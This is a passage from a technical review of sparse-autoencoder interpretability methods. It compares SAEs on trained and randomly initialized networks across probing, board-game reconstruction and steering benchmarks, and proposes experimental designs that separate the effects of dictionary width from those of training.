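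Single-latent probing did distinguish the two networks in the experiment. The SAEs on the random network did about as well as individual activation coordinates, or worse, while those on the trained network did significantly better. The automated interpretability score was only slightly higher for the trained network.

### Board games as a harder test

A stronger test uses concepts that no single token reveals. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small networks trained to predict moves in chess and Othello. The networks received only lists of moves, so they had to compute where the pieces were. The researchers trained SAEs on these networks and on randomly initialized copies.

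The coverage score is the F1 score of the latent that best detects each property of the board, such as a knight on f3, averaged over all properties. The board reconstruction score measures how well latents predict whole boards from new games, using only latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a property.

| SAE trained on | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
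|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Most of the very large reconstruction gap comes from the difference between the trained and random networks. A linear classifier trained directly on the activations reached an F1 of 0.98 for chess positions in the trained network but only 0.26 in the random one. Little board information was available in the random network for any SAE to find.

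The size of the gap also depends on the property. These are the best reconstruction scores for some of the chess properties:

| Property | Random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Squares under threat | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| The player may still castle | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| The player still has a queen | 0.95 | 0.97 |

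The random network does well on properties that correlate with the move number. Early in a game, players are more likely to have a queen and the right to castle, and the move number appears in the text right where the researchers measured the activations. The notation marks a check with a plus sign only a few characters earlier, but a linear classifier couldn't detect even that from the random network's activations.

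Karvonen and colleagues guarded against this shortcut by ignoring pieces on their starting squares when scoring piece positions. The first layer of the trained chess network contains very little information about the board, yet an SAE on that layer had a reconstruction score of 0.52 with those pieces included, compared with 0.01 without them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no equivalent precaution in the language-model benchmarks it reviewed.

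Coverage is less reliable than reconstruction here. Coverage of whether the player can give check on the next move was 0.52 in the random network and 0.54 in the trained one. A latent that fired on every position would also score 0.52 if the property held in 35% of positions. Coverage scores for common properties should therefore be held to a higher standard than scores for rare ones.

The board-game results are compatible with those of Heap and colleagues, because a random network can support good descriptions of individual tokens while lacking almost everything that a trained network has to compute from several tokens. An experiment's result depends heavily on whether recognizing tokens is enough to pass the test.

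Measuring connections between latents can also show what training adds. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the input of a network component and another on its output, with a penalty that encourages each output latent to depend on only a few input latents. With 32 latents active on each side, each token has 1,024 possible connections. The SAEs could make these connections much sparser in trained Pythia models than in re-randomized ones, while the latents remained about as easy to describe as those of ordinary SAEs. Farnik and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, but it tests how the network uses its features, which descriptions of individual latents leave out.

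### What varied when the width did

The comparison between trained and random networks provides little evidence about the effect of width, because for each model the SAEs had the same number of latents in every condition and were all trained. Whether the scores are similar or different, they can't show whether width produced them.

Some additional experiments varied width. On Pythia-160M, Heap and colleagues used expansion factors from 16 to 128 (12,288 to 98,304 latents). The scores were fairly stable, and the ranking of the conditions did not change. On Pythia-1B, they tried an expansion factor of only 2 with four active latents. Reconstruction was clearly worse, but the description scores were similar to those of the much wider SAEs.

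A dictionary evidently doesn't need to be very wide to have describable latents. The narrow dictionary had 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, but a few thousand common tokens make up most ordinary text. A trained SAE can easily learn latents for many of these tokens, whether or not the underlying network has learned anything.

Description scores rose with model size in every condition except the noise control. Because the expansion factor stayed at 64, the dictionaries grew too, from 32,768 latents for the smallest model to 262,144 for the largest. Heap and colleagues suspect that latents in larger dictionaries are more specific and therefore easier to describe. But network size and dictionary size increased together, so this trend doesn't show how much each contributed to the higher scores.

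In the board-game experiments, SAEs with 8,192 latents had better coverage and board reconstruction than SAEs with 4,096, although they did not differ on the usual measures of reconstruction error and sparsity. Extra latents would improve coverage somewhat by chance, but in the 512 dimensions of these networks, doubling the number of random directions raises the expected best cosine similarity only from about 0.16 to 0.17. Most of the improvement probably came from what the additional latents learned.

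## Steering with learned and random directions

Steering can look like stronger evidence than descriptions or probes because it tests what a latent's decoder vector does to the language model, not just when the latent fires. When Templeton and colleagues amplified a single latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. But a language model reacts to almost any large change in its activations, so a steering result is evidence about the SAE only if a random vector of the same length would not have had the same effect.

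### What a push can do by itself

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, steered Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, by changing the activation x at every token:

x ← x + α · m_j · w_j

Here w_j is the unit-length decoder vector of latent j, m_j is the latent's highest activation in a large set of texts, and α sets the strength. At their setting of α = 2, the added vector's length is twice that highest activation. The equation uses nothing else from the SAE, so the model receives the same kind of input whether the vector is learned or random.

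The size of the added vector matters for both learned and random directions. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding one of the same length turns the activation by about 45°. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, added vectors that turned the activation by about 50°. A turn that large would very likely change the output.

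The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Danilov and colleagues left out layer 29 of 34 because steering there had little effect, with only five blocks left.

An experimenter can also get an effect by trying many vectors. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) describes a procedure that takes the latents active across a batch of examples, tries each decoder vector at different layers and strengths, and records the best. Many other methods choose latents by comparing their activity on two contrasting datasets, according to *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026). These searches are reasonable for controlling a model, but comparing the selected vector with one random vector no longer isolates what the SAE learned.

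With enough optimization, a vector can make a language model produce almost any output. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) trained individual vectors to make a model output specific sequences, including tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. One vector could encode up to 28 random tokens almost perfectly. The model can't have learned a feature for every meaningless sequence, so the fact that a vector controls the output doesn't show that it is one of the model's features.

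### Change, coherence and agreement with the label

A change in the output is the weakest result a steering experiment can produce, and the size of that change is a poor guide to whether a direction means anything. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) measures how far the next-token predictions move, assuming that functionally important directions move them more on average. That assumption isn't always safe. In Quemy's experiment, random directions moved GPT-2's predictions further than high-variance directions did. However, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to pushes toward activations it really produces than to random pushes.

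A coherent change in the output is better evidence, though automatic checks can miss a breakdown. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that the usual detectors for loops and abnormal lengths found no degeneration in some sets of outputs whose lexical diversity had fallen to a third of normal.

The best evidence is a change that the latent's label predicted in advance. Even this can depend on the steering strength, which a test at only one strength could easily miss. One latent in Qwen3-1.7B is labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activate it most. Without steering, the model included such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the latent with a coefficient of 500 switched the model to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At 1,000, no disclaimers remained.

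Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also compared learned and random directions at the same degree of distortion. They pushed against three latents at once, including the one for disclaimers, while the model wrote recipes and instructions for changing a tyre. Some answers kept their grammatical structure but were filled with placeholder words. A detector flagged 7 of 72 answers, a rate nearly 40 times higher than the 6 of 2,400 it flagged with 50 random directions.

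Both direction and size clearly mattered here. But the detector counts only placeholder text, which is the kind of damage the three latents cause. Learned directions also did more of this kind of damage than random ones in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which makes the result more convincing. The random directions caused other damage, reducing the output's lexical diversity by about a third. Another limitation is that all 72 answers come from one combined vector.

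### Fifty random directions per layer

Danilov and colleagues studied how Gemma represents its default Assistant, the personas it plays and the characters in its stories. They steered with each candidate latent in both directions on 12 prompts, generating 72 outputs per latent in six groups of 12. They then used a language model to look for a recurring change in the outputs. A latent passed if the change appeared in at least 10 of the 12 outputs in two or more groups. The researchers classified the effect of each passing latent by hand.

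They repeated this with 50 random directions per layer, scaled to the peak activations of real latents.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions that passed, of 50 | 36 | 30 | 20 |
| Of these, no consistent kind of effect | 69% | 77% | 85% |
| Selected latents | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Of these, no consistent kind of effect | 26% | 26% | 21% |
| Random directions with Assistant effects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
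| Selected latents with Assistant effects | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Many random directions passed because the judge had no label to check and could accept any recurring change. A direction had "no consistent kind of effect" if its effects differed between groups or were too weak to classify. Of the 50 random directions in each of the three layers, 11, 7 and 3 had a recognizable effect. Some made the text "melancholic" or "grounded", and one introduced the concept of burdens. An experimenter who found these directions in an SAE would probably have considered them modest successes.

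The selected latents did much better than the random directions, which went through only the steering test. The latents also had to fire in a large share of the samples and distinguish the Assistant, personas and stories from each other, and most had to keep firing when the researchers reworded the prompts. At layer 9, these requirements and the steering test reduced 11,755 active latents to 108. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of training and selection. Steering with unselected latents from the same SAE would help separate the two.

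No random direction produced an Assistant effect, such as making a persona admit that it is an AI or making a character offer help. This is limited evidence that random directions differ from learned ones, because such effects were rare among the selected latents too. If the random directions that passed had produced these effects at the same rate as the selected latents, the chance of seeing none would have been about 6% at layer 9, 51% at layer 17 and 81% at layer 22.

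Learned and random directions differ more clearly in their narrative effects, which make the text more literary. At layer 9, a quarter of the selected latents had a narrative effect, but none of the 36 random directions did. If random directions had these effects at the same rate, the chance of seeing none in 36 would be about 1 in 30,000. Learned directions do something different here, though part of the difference must come from selecting latents that are active in stories.

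Danilov and colleagues also compared the effects of steering with individual latents and with random latents from the SAE. They defined an axis from the Assistant's average activation to that of the personas, then measured how far steering moved later activations along it. Any vector that points partly along the axis will move activations somewhat, so they estimated this effect from 40 random latents and subtracted it. The 11 narrative latents whose suppression brings back the Assistant still had an effect after the subtraction.

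Each effect, at the layer where it was largest, was between 1.0 and 3.7 standard deviations above the level expected from random latents. If the random latents follow a normal distribution, about one in six would match the weakest effect, but only about one in 10,000 would match the strongest. The paper's p-values, which are below one in a million at most layers, show that a latent's effect is consistent across prompts, but not that few random latents would do as well.

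### Random choices among promising latents

Learned latents can also be selected at random. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested whether the highest-scoring latents are the best ones to steer with. They scored each latent by how much its activity differs between examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. The usual method combines the top 100. In 32 runs on Gemma-2-2B, Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these partly random sets steered better than the top 100.

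This result provides little evidence about random directions, because every vector came from a trained SAE and was among the 150 most promising. It isn't strong evidence against the ranking either. If the order within ranks 51 to 150 were meaningless, the usual top 100 would be another random set, and about half of the 32 runs should beat it. Even with a fairly good ranking, a few runs would probably beat the top 100 by chance. Showing that the winning sets are better would require testing them on fresh prompts.

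Liu and colleagues then replaced some of the chosen latents with others that have similar decoder vectors. This raised the success rate for steering sentiment on Gemma-2-2B by 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the ranking method. The rate was 38.5% without steering and 44 to 50% with the four original SAE methods. Steering with promising latents evidently mattered more than which of the top candidates were used.

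### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared SAE steering with other ways of controlling a model. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B from published descriptions of SAE latents. Each method had to work a concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

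score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. In a later experiment with the same scoring, a model steered toward alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about excessive drinking. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score was 1.5. A model steered toward China was asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and gave a guide to Beijing. It got full marks for the concept but 0 overall.

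Averaged over the four layers, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added weight matrices, scored 0.615. SAE steering scored 0.165, below the difference in means (0.239), which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. SAEs beat some other simple methods, including steering with the direction of a linear probe (0.098).

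Wu and colleagues didn't test random directions. A random direction would probably score close to zero, because it would rarely introduce a concept chosen in advance. One method that trained a vector directly on examples of the concept averaged only 0.026, so even low scores are hard to get on this benchmark. The SAE score of 0.165 is low compared with prompting but may still be well above chance.

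They also tested whether searching the dictionary helps. For each concept, they replaced the original latent with the one, out of about 16,000, that best detected the concept in labelled examples. Average detection AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A wide dictionary can therefore score well on a probing test without giving an experimenter better control over the model.

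### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. A latent can detect a word without making the model write it. For example, one latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared. Amplifying another latent, in layer 22, by a suitable amount made the model write naturally about a girl's messy hair. So a latent may be meaningful even if amplifying it doesn't steer the model.

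Their output score identifies latents like the one for hair:

1. Compare the decoder vector with the vectors that the model uses to predict each token, and list the 20 tokens that it favours most.
2. Amplify the latent strongly on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".
3. Find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. Call its rank r, its probability p and the size of the vocabulary V, and compute (1 − r/V) · p.
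4. Subtract the same quantity without steering.

The score is high when amplifying the latent makes one of its favoured tokens likely. High scores occur mainly in later layers. Few latents both detect and promote the same tokens.

Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part of AxBench on Gemma-2-9B and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
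| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained on labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but some of it came from the rerun, before they filtered anything. At layer 31, the rerun alone accounts for three quarters of the gain. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the rerun's higher scores. Filtering improved steering by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 over their own unfiltered scores.

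The filtered average also includes only concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the scores for prompting, LoRA and the other methods cover all concepts. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, particularly if they correspond to specific words. Arad and colleagues found that random subsets of latents, the same size as the filtered set, brought no significant improvement in a related test, so the smaller number of latents doesn't explain the improvement from filtering. Scoring LoRA and prompting on only the remaining concepts would show whether those concepts are easier.

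A random direction also has 20 favoured tokens, and steering strongly enough along it in a late layer would tend to make some of them more likely. So some random directions might pass the filter, though their favoured tokens would probably have little in common. Without output scores for random directions, it is hard to say how much we can infer about training from a high score.

### Supervised selection from a wider dictionary

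In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected latents with labelled data instead. They used SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B. Their data came from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as baseball. For each latent-tag pair, they calculated a version of the F1 score that adjusts for how common the tag is. They dropped rare tags and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs from each forum.

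On several forums, the chosen latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result. Prompting was still better overall, but most of its lead disappeared when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the concept was present. A hundred random latents with their published labels scored close to the original AxBench result, so the improvement is unlikely to come from the width of the SAE or a more generous judge alone.

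The output score helped only modestly. The selected latents still steered better than random ones without it and with the published labels in place of the tags. This is good evidence that latents that clearly detect a topic can also influence whether the model writes about it. However, Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it.

This result can be reconciled with AxBench, where choosing the best detector did not improve steering, because the two studies searched for latents differently. Wu and colleagues fixed the concept first and looked for a matching latent. Jørgensen and Hansen searched all the latents and tags together and kept only the clearest matches, so concepts without a good latent dropped out. Even 50 different latents would be less than 0.04% of the dictionary. Their result shows how well the best latents can steer, but someone who needs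 to steer toward a particular concept may not find a latent for it.

Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on the original ones, possibly because the new labels were simpler. The LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, so the apparent tie may partly reflect easier concepts.

### How much the search could explain

None of these studies applied the same selection to a random dictionary as to the SAE. Arad and colleagues, like Jørgensen and Hansen, used randomly chosen learned latents as their baseline. Danilov and colleagues used random directions but applied only the last stage of their selection to them. In their editing experiment, Korznikov and colleagues did select among frozen random decoder vectors, but a trained encoder determined when each vector was active. These vectors did much worse than fully trained ones at layer 12.

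The closest comparison doesn't use an SAE. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B worked examples in English, then a maths problem in one of 12 other languages. To help the model switch, they took the average difference between its activations for the two languages and added it to its activations on the examples. For each language, they used separate problems to choose among 96 combinations of layer, strength and position.

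Accuracy was 61.0% without steering, 65.9% with the right language's vector and 62.4% with random vectors of the same length. The random vectors achieved 29% of the right vector's improvement and did slightly better than the vector for the most distant language, at 62.1%. Tuning the layer, strength and position could partly adapt a random vector to the task. But this experiment averaged three random draws per language, so it doesn't show what the best of thousands of random vectors would achieve.

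Even the best of thousands of random directions would probably be poor at steering toward a concept chosen in advance. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions, and the best of 131,000 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with the concept's direction. Steering along it would move the activation about twelve times as far in irrelevant directions as toward the concept. If a perfectly aligned vector had to be 0.3 times as long as the activation to have the desired effect, the random one would have to be nearly four times as long as the activation. Adding it would turn the activation by about 75°, and the output would probably become incoherent.

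Accidental alignment is much less useful for steering than for detection. A latent that is weakly aligned with a prominent concept can still detect it, but steering requires adding the whole vector, including everything unrelated to the concept. Extra width alone should therefore do little to improve scores on steering benchmarks that fix the concept beforehand, but experimenters who name the effect after seeing it are far more likely to find one by luck.

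### Crowded decoder vectors

Width also affects how close together a dictionary's decoder vectors are. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether this closeness predicts how hard a latent is to steer with. They measured the smallest steering coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts by ten percentage points. They compared SAEs of two widths at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using 100 latents from each that were more active on the relevant prompts and passed a test of their effect on the output.

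| | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine with the nearest decoder vector | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Same for random directions (calculated) | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Average cosine with the 50 nearest | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Average coefficient needed | 3.39 | 3.39 |
| Latents that never reached the threshold | 12% | 11% |
| Rank correlation between crowding and coefficient | −0.29 | −0.44 |

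Within each SAE, latents with closer neighbours tended to need a smaller push. The correlation was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (−0.55), weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, and close to zero at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B and among the latents in Qwen3-8B that reached the threshold.

Khan and colleagues add the steering vector directly to the model's activation, and the model does not use the dictionary, so deleting every neighbouring latent from the SAE would leave the output exactly the same. This conflicts with their suggestion that steering with a crowded latent also activates its neighbours, which add to the effect. If crowding itself made steering easier, latents from the wider and much more crowded dictionary should also have required smaller coefficients, but the average coefficient was the same.

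More likely, training places many latents near directions that matter for the behaviour, and any vector near those directions steers well. The latents that were easier to steer with had neighbours that pointed more toward the average direction of the selected latents, with a mean cosine of 0.13 compared with 0.04. Random directions hardly become more crowded when their number quadruples, so most of the crowding in these SAEs must come from training.

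## How to design a comparison that controls for width

Each experiment so far leaves out part of the comparison. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen baselines all had the same width, Shen tested a completely untrained dictionary but at only one width, and most steering studies compared learned directions with other learned directions. A better experiment would vary width and training separately and report how much of each score an untrained dictionary gets.

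### The width share of a score

A simple summary compares a random dictionary with a trained one of the same width and L0:

width share = (random score − floor) / (trained score − floor)

The floor is the score a metric gives to a dictionary with no information. A share of 0 means the random dictionary does no better than the floor, and a share of 1 means it does as well as the trained one. The share describes the score, so a share of 0.6 doesn't mean 60% of the latents are meaningless.

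In one-latent probing on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, guessing scores 0.50, and the fully trained BatchTopK SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tested scored 0.721, a gain of 0.221. Their SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.692, which is 0.87 of that gain (0.192/0.221). Their SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.638, which is 0.62 of it (0.138/0.221). The 0.62 is the better estimate of what width provides, because probing depends on the encoder, and the frozen-decoder SAE's encoder was trained.

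Even 0.62 is probably too high, because the raw coordinates also carry information about the concepts. When Karvonen and colleagues probed the raw coordinates at this layer instead of latents, they got 0.65. Using that score as the floor changes the result completely:

| BatchTopK SAE | Score | Share with floor 0.50 | Share with floor 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder, covariance | 0.692 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
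| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.638 | 0.62 | −0.17 |

By this measure, 73,728 random latents are no more useful than the 2,304 coordinates they come from. The two groups ran their evaluations separately, and a difference of 0.01 could easily be noise. But the floor of 0.50 only shows how much of the score is possible without a learned encoder, and crediting width would require an improvement over the raw coordinates.

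The share also isn't unique if width and training interact. Suppose an experimenter gets these scores:

| | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Trained | 0.62 | 0.72 |

Widening adds 0.04 to the untrained dictionary's score and 0.10 to the trained one's. The total improvement from narrow and untrained to wide and trained is 0.12, so width accounts for a third of it if widening is counted first and five sixths if training is counted first. Averaging the two orders gives 58%, but this is only a convention, so publishing all four scores is safer. Width and training are likely to interact in this way because a trained dictionary can use extra latents to represent more concepts, while an untrained one only gets more random draws.

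### Metrics with almost no range

A ratio becomes meaningless when the trained score is close to the floor. Korznikov and colleagues trained a baseline JumpReLU SAE with a covariance-matched frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B. Its explained variance was 0.000 and its probing score was 0.500, so apparently none of its latents fire. It still scored 0.485 in causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

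The trained dictionary scored 0.042 higher than the dead one, and the trained score has a standard deviation of 0.012 across seeds. The frozen encoder scored 0.498. Its share of the gap between the floor and the trained score is 0.31 if the floor is 0.485 and −0.07 if the floor is 0.50, so neither figure is worth reporting.

The dead dictionary's score may also help explain why editing fails at this layer. Karvonen and colleagues' test replaces the activation with the dictionary's output and doesn't add back the reconstruction error, so a dead dictionary erases whatever the activation at "Paris" contained. We would expect a score near 0.5 if this erasure changed almost none of the model's answers, which fits the idea that the information has already moved to a later token.

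A metric also needs an upper reference point. In SAEBench, a supervised method that learns its own directions for the editing task scores 0.87, well above the 0.72 of the trained SAE on Gemma's layer 12, so the metric leaves room for improvement. Running a dead dictionary and a supervised method first would show whether a metric can detect differences at a given layer.

### Crossing encoder, decoder, network and width

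A full design tests every combination of trained or random encoder, decoder and network at several widths. For Gemma, the widths could be 2,304, 9,216, 36,864 and 147,456. The narrowest is important because it has random latents but no expansion.

If only the encoder or only the decoder is random, the other should be trained with the random one held fixed, because a random encoder put into a trained SAE would not match its decoder. A completely random SAE needs no training, and TopK gives it the right number of active latents. Karvonen and colleagues ran their benchmark on an untrained checkpoint for SAEs with about 16,000 latents.

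Training the other three kinds of SAE on two networks, at four widths and with five seeds each, would take 120 runs. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 GPU-hours per SAE, and at that rate the runs would take about 60 days on one GPU. Most experimenters can do less, because probing and automated descriptions need only the encoder comparison and steering needs only the decoder comparison.

Comparisons between two dictionaries should fix the width, the dimension and the number of active latents, and let the parameter count differ. Mendoza-Smith argues against giving both dictionaries the same number of learned parameters. The expander SAE for Qwen2.5-3B has 16,384 latents with seven learned decoder values each. An ordinary decoder with the same number of learned values would have only 56 latents in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and could hardly be called a wide dictionary.

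Training SAEs on a randomized copy of the network helps rule out effects of the SAE training procedure. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) examines how unevenly a dictionary's latents share the space they span. Training a TopK SAE on any data might produce some unevenness, so random numbers would have been a poor control. The paper instead compares two sets of SAEs that EleutherAI trained with the same recipe, one on the small model SmolLM2-135M and one on a randomly initialized copy. The unevenness was close to its minimum on the random copy and higher on the trained model in all ten layers. The comparison is clean but covers only one pair of networks.

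An experimenter can also vary the amount of learning gradually. Korznikov and colleagues did this with the soft-frozen decoder at Gemma's layer 12:

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
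| 1 (frozen decoder, uniform) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

They emphasize how little the probing and editing scores fall as the limit tightens. But most of the loss in editing and reconstruction comes in the last step, from 0.95 to completely frozen. A decoder that can move by even 18° is evidently a poor substitute for a frozen one.

### Matching everything except training

Two dictionaries can have the same average L0 and still differ in sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* compares a trained SAE with a random encoder that has one threshold for all latents. The SAE averaged 127.8 active latents and the random encoder averaged 122.6, but the random encoder's median was only 50, and 11% of its latents never fired on the calibration sample. A shared threshold works badly when activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Giving each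 random latent its own threshold, so that its firing rate matches that of a trained latent, would remove most of this difference. TopK would fix the number of active latents on each input but could still leave many latents dead.

Every comparison should also report the rate of dead latents. They are not a serious problem in the main experiments of Korznikov and colleagues, where the reported rates are 0.1% for full training, 0.5% for the frozen decoder and 1% for the frozen encoder.

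The covariance of the activations is harder to match, because a random network lacks the dominant directions of a trained one. One remedy is to add a third dataset of Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the trained network's activations. An SAE trained on this noise would show how much of a reconstruction score comes from the covariance alone.

Steering experiments should compare vectors of the same length, chosen in advance. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports steering with 15 SAEs at a strength fixed beforehand. A random vector of the same length recovered 13.4% of the intended effect. All 15 SAEs did better, but only two beat the difference in means. At one and a half times that strength or more, the random vector reached 48%, so reporting the best result over all strengths would have made random vectors look far more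 capable.

The experimenter should also search both dictionaries in the same way, whether by screening latents for good descriptions, trying 96 settings or picking the best of 73,728 latents. For both, the experimenter should select on one part of the data and score on another. SAEBench already does this. It chooses latents for probing on 4,000 training examples per task and scores them on 1,000 new ones, and it trains the editing mask on 7,000 examples and tests it on 3,000.

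Using the same procedure is not always enough, because the procedure may only suit one of the dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, for example, the result depends on the extra weight for rare latents. These are the mean reciprocal ranks with and without it:

| Task | Random, unweighted | SAE, unweighted | Random, weighted | SAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
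| Russian terms to English | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath (formal mathematics) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light (formal mathematics) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Without weighting, the trained SAE does worse than the random dictionary on two of these tasks and equally well on the third. With weighting, it does much better than the random dictionary on all three, apparently because the weighting suppresses common latents that otherwise obscure the informative ones. Someone who had tested only the unweighted version would have concluded that training was useless or harmful, so trying a few reasonable procedures on both dictionaries is worthwhile.

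Every comparison should also include raw activations, prepared with the same care. On the HOL Light task, they scored 0.54 without whitening and 0.79 with it, which cut the SAE's lead from 0.36 to 0.11. Whitening rescales the activations to equal variance in all directions. But it lowered the score for matching Chinese terms from 0.65 to 0.14, so no single version of the raw activations is the right baseline for every task. For readouts that use all the latents, the infinite-width kernel is another useful reference.

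### What to expect as width grows

Plotting the scores of trained and untrained dictionaries against width would help separate the explanations, because they predict different curves for a test that uses the single best latent:

| Main source of the score | Untrained dictionary | Trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the raw activations | Good at m = d, then nearly flat | About the same |
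| Chance matches | Rises slowly | Rises about as slowly |
| Learned features | Stays low | Much higher, and rises until it has enough latents for the concepts |
| The text itself | Depends on how easily random directions detect tokens | Equally good on a random network |

Widening a dictionary from 2,304 to 147,456 latents raises the best random cosine by only about 24%. If a trained dictionary improves much more than an untrained one over this range, chance can't be the main reason. A flat or falling curve is harder to interpret, since a wide SAE may split a concept across several latents.

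For reconstruction and for readouts over all the latents, the gap should shrink at very large widths even if training works well, because the untrained dictionary approaches its limit and the trained one has less room left to improve. The width that an untrained dictionary needs to match the trained one is more informative. By the earlier estimate, 34 million random directions would explain about 0.62 of the variance with 160 active, while a trained SAE with 73,728 latents explains 0.85. Training therefore improves reconstruction more than a 460-fold increase in width does. This measure also doesn't depend on a choice of floor.

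### Control tasks with random labels

A control task keeps the latents and randomizes the labels, the opposite of an untrained dictionary. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks for classifiers that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A classifier can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

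A linear classifier scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A classifier with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its success depends much less on what ELMo learned about grammar. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on real parts of speech.

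Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained network that processes ELMo's word vectors:

| Activations | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The untrained network comes within 0.3 points of ELMo's second layer in accuracy but has only two thirds of its selectivity. If floors differ this much, each dictionary or network needs its own floor. The ratio can also become meaningless. When the task was to find the word each word in a sentence depends on, the untrained network had a selectivity of −4.3, because the control task was easier than the real one.

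The same method would work for SAEs. Giving each word a fixed random label is stricter than drawing a new label for each example. With new labels, even the best latent scores about 0.5 on held-out text. A latent for one common word can do better when labels are fixed, because the word appears again in the test set with the same label. This matters because SAEs, including those trained on random networks, have many latents for single tokens.

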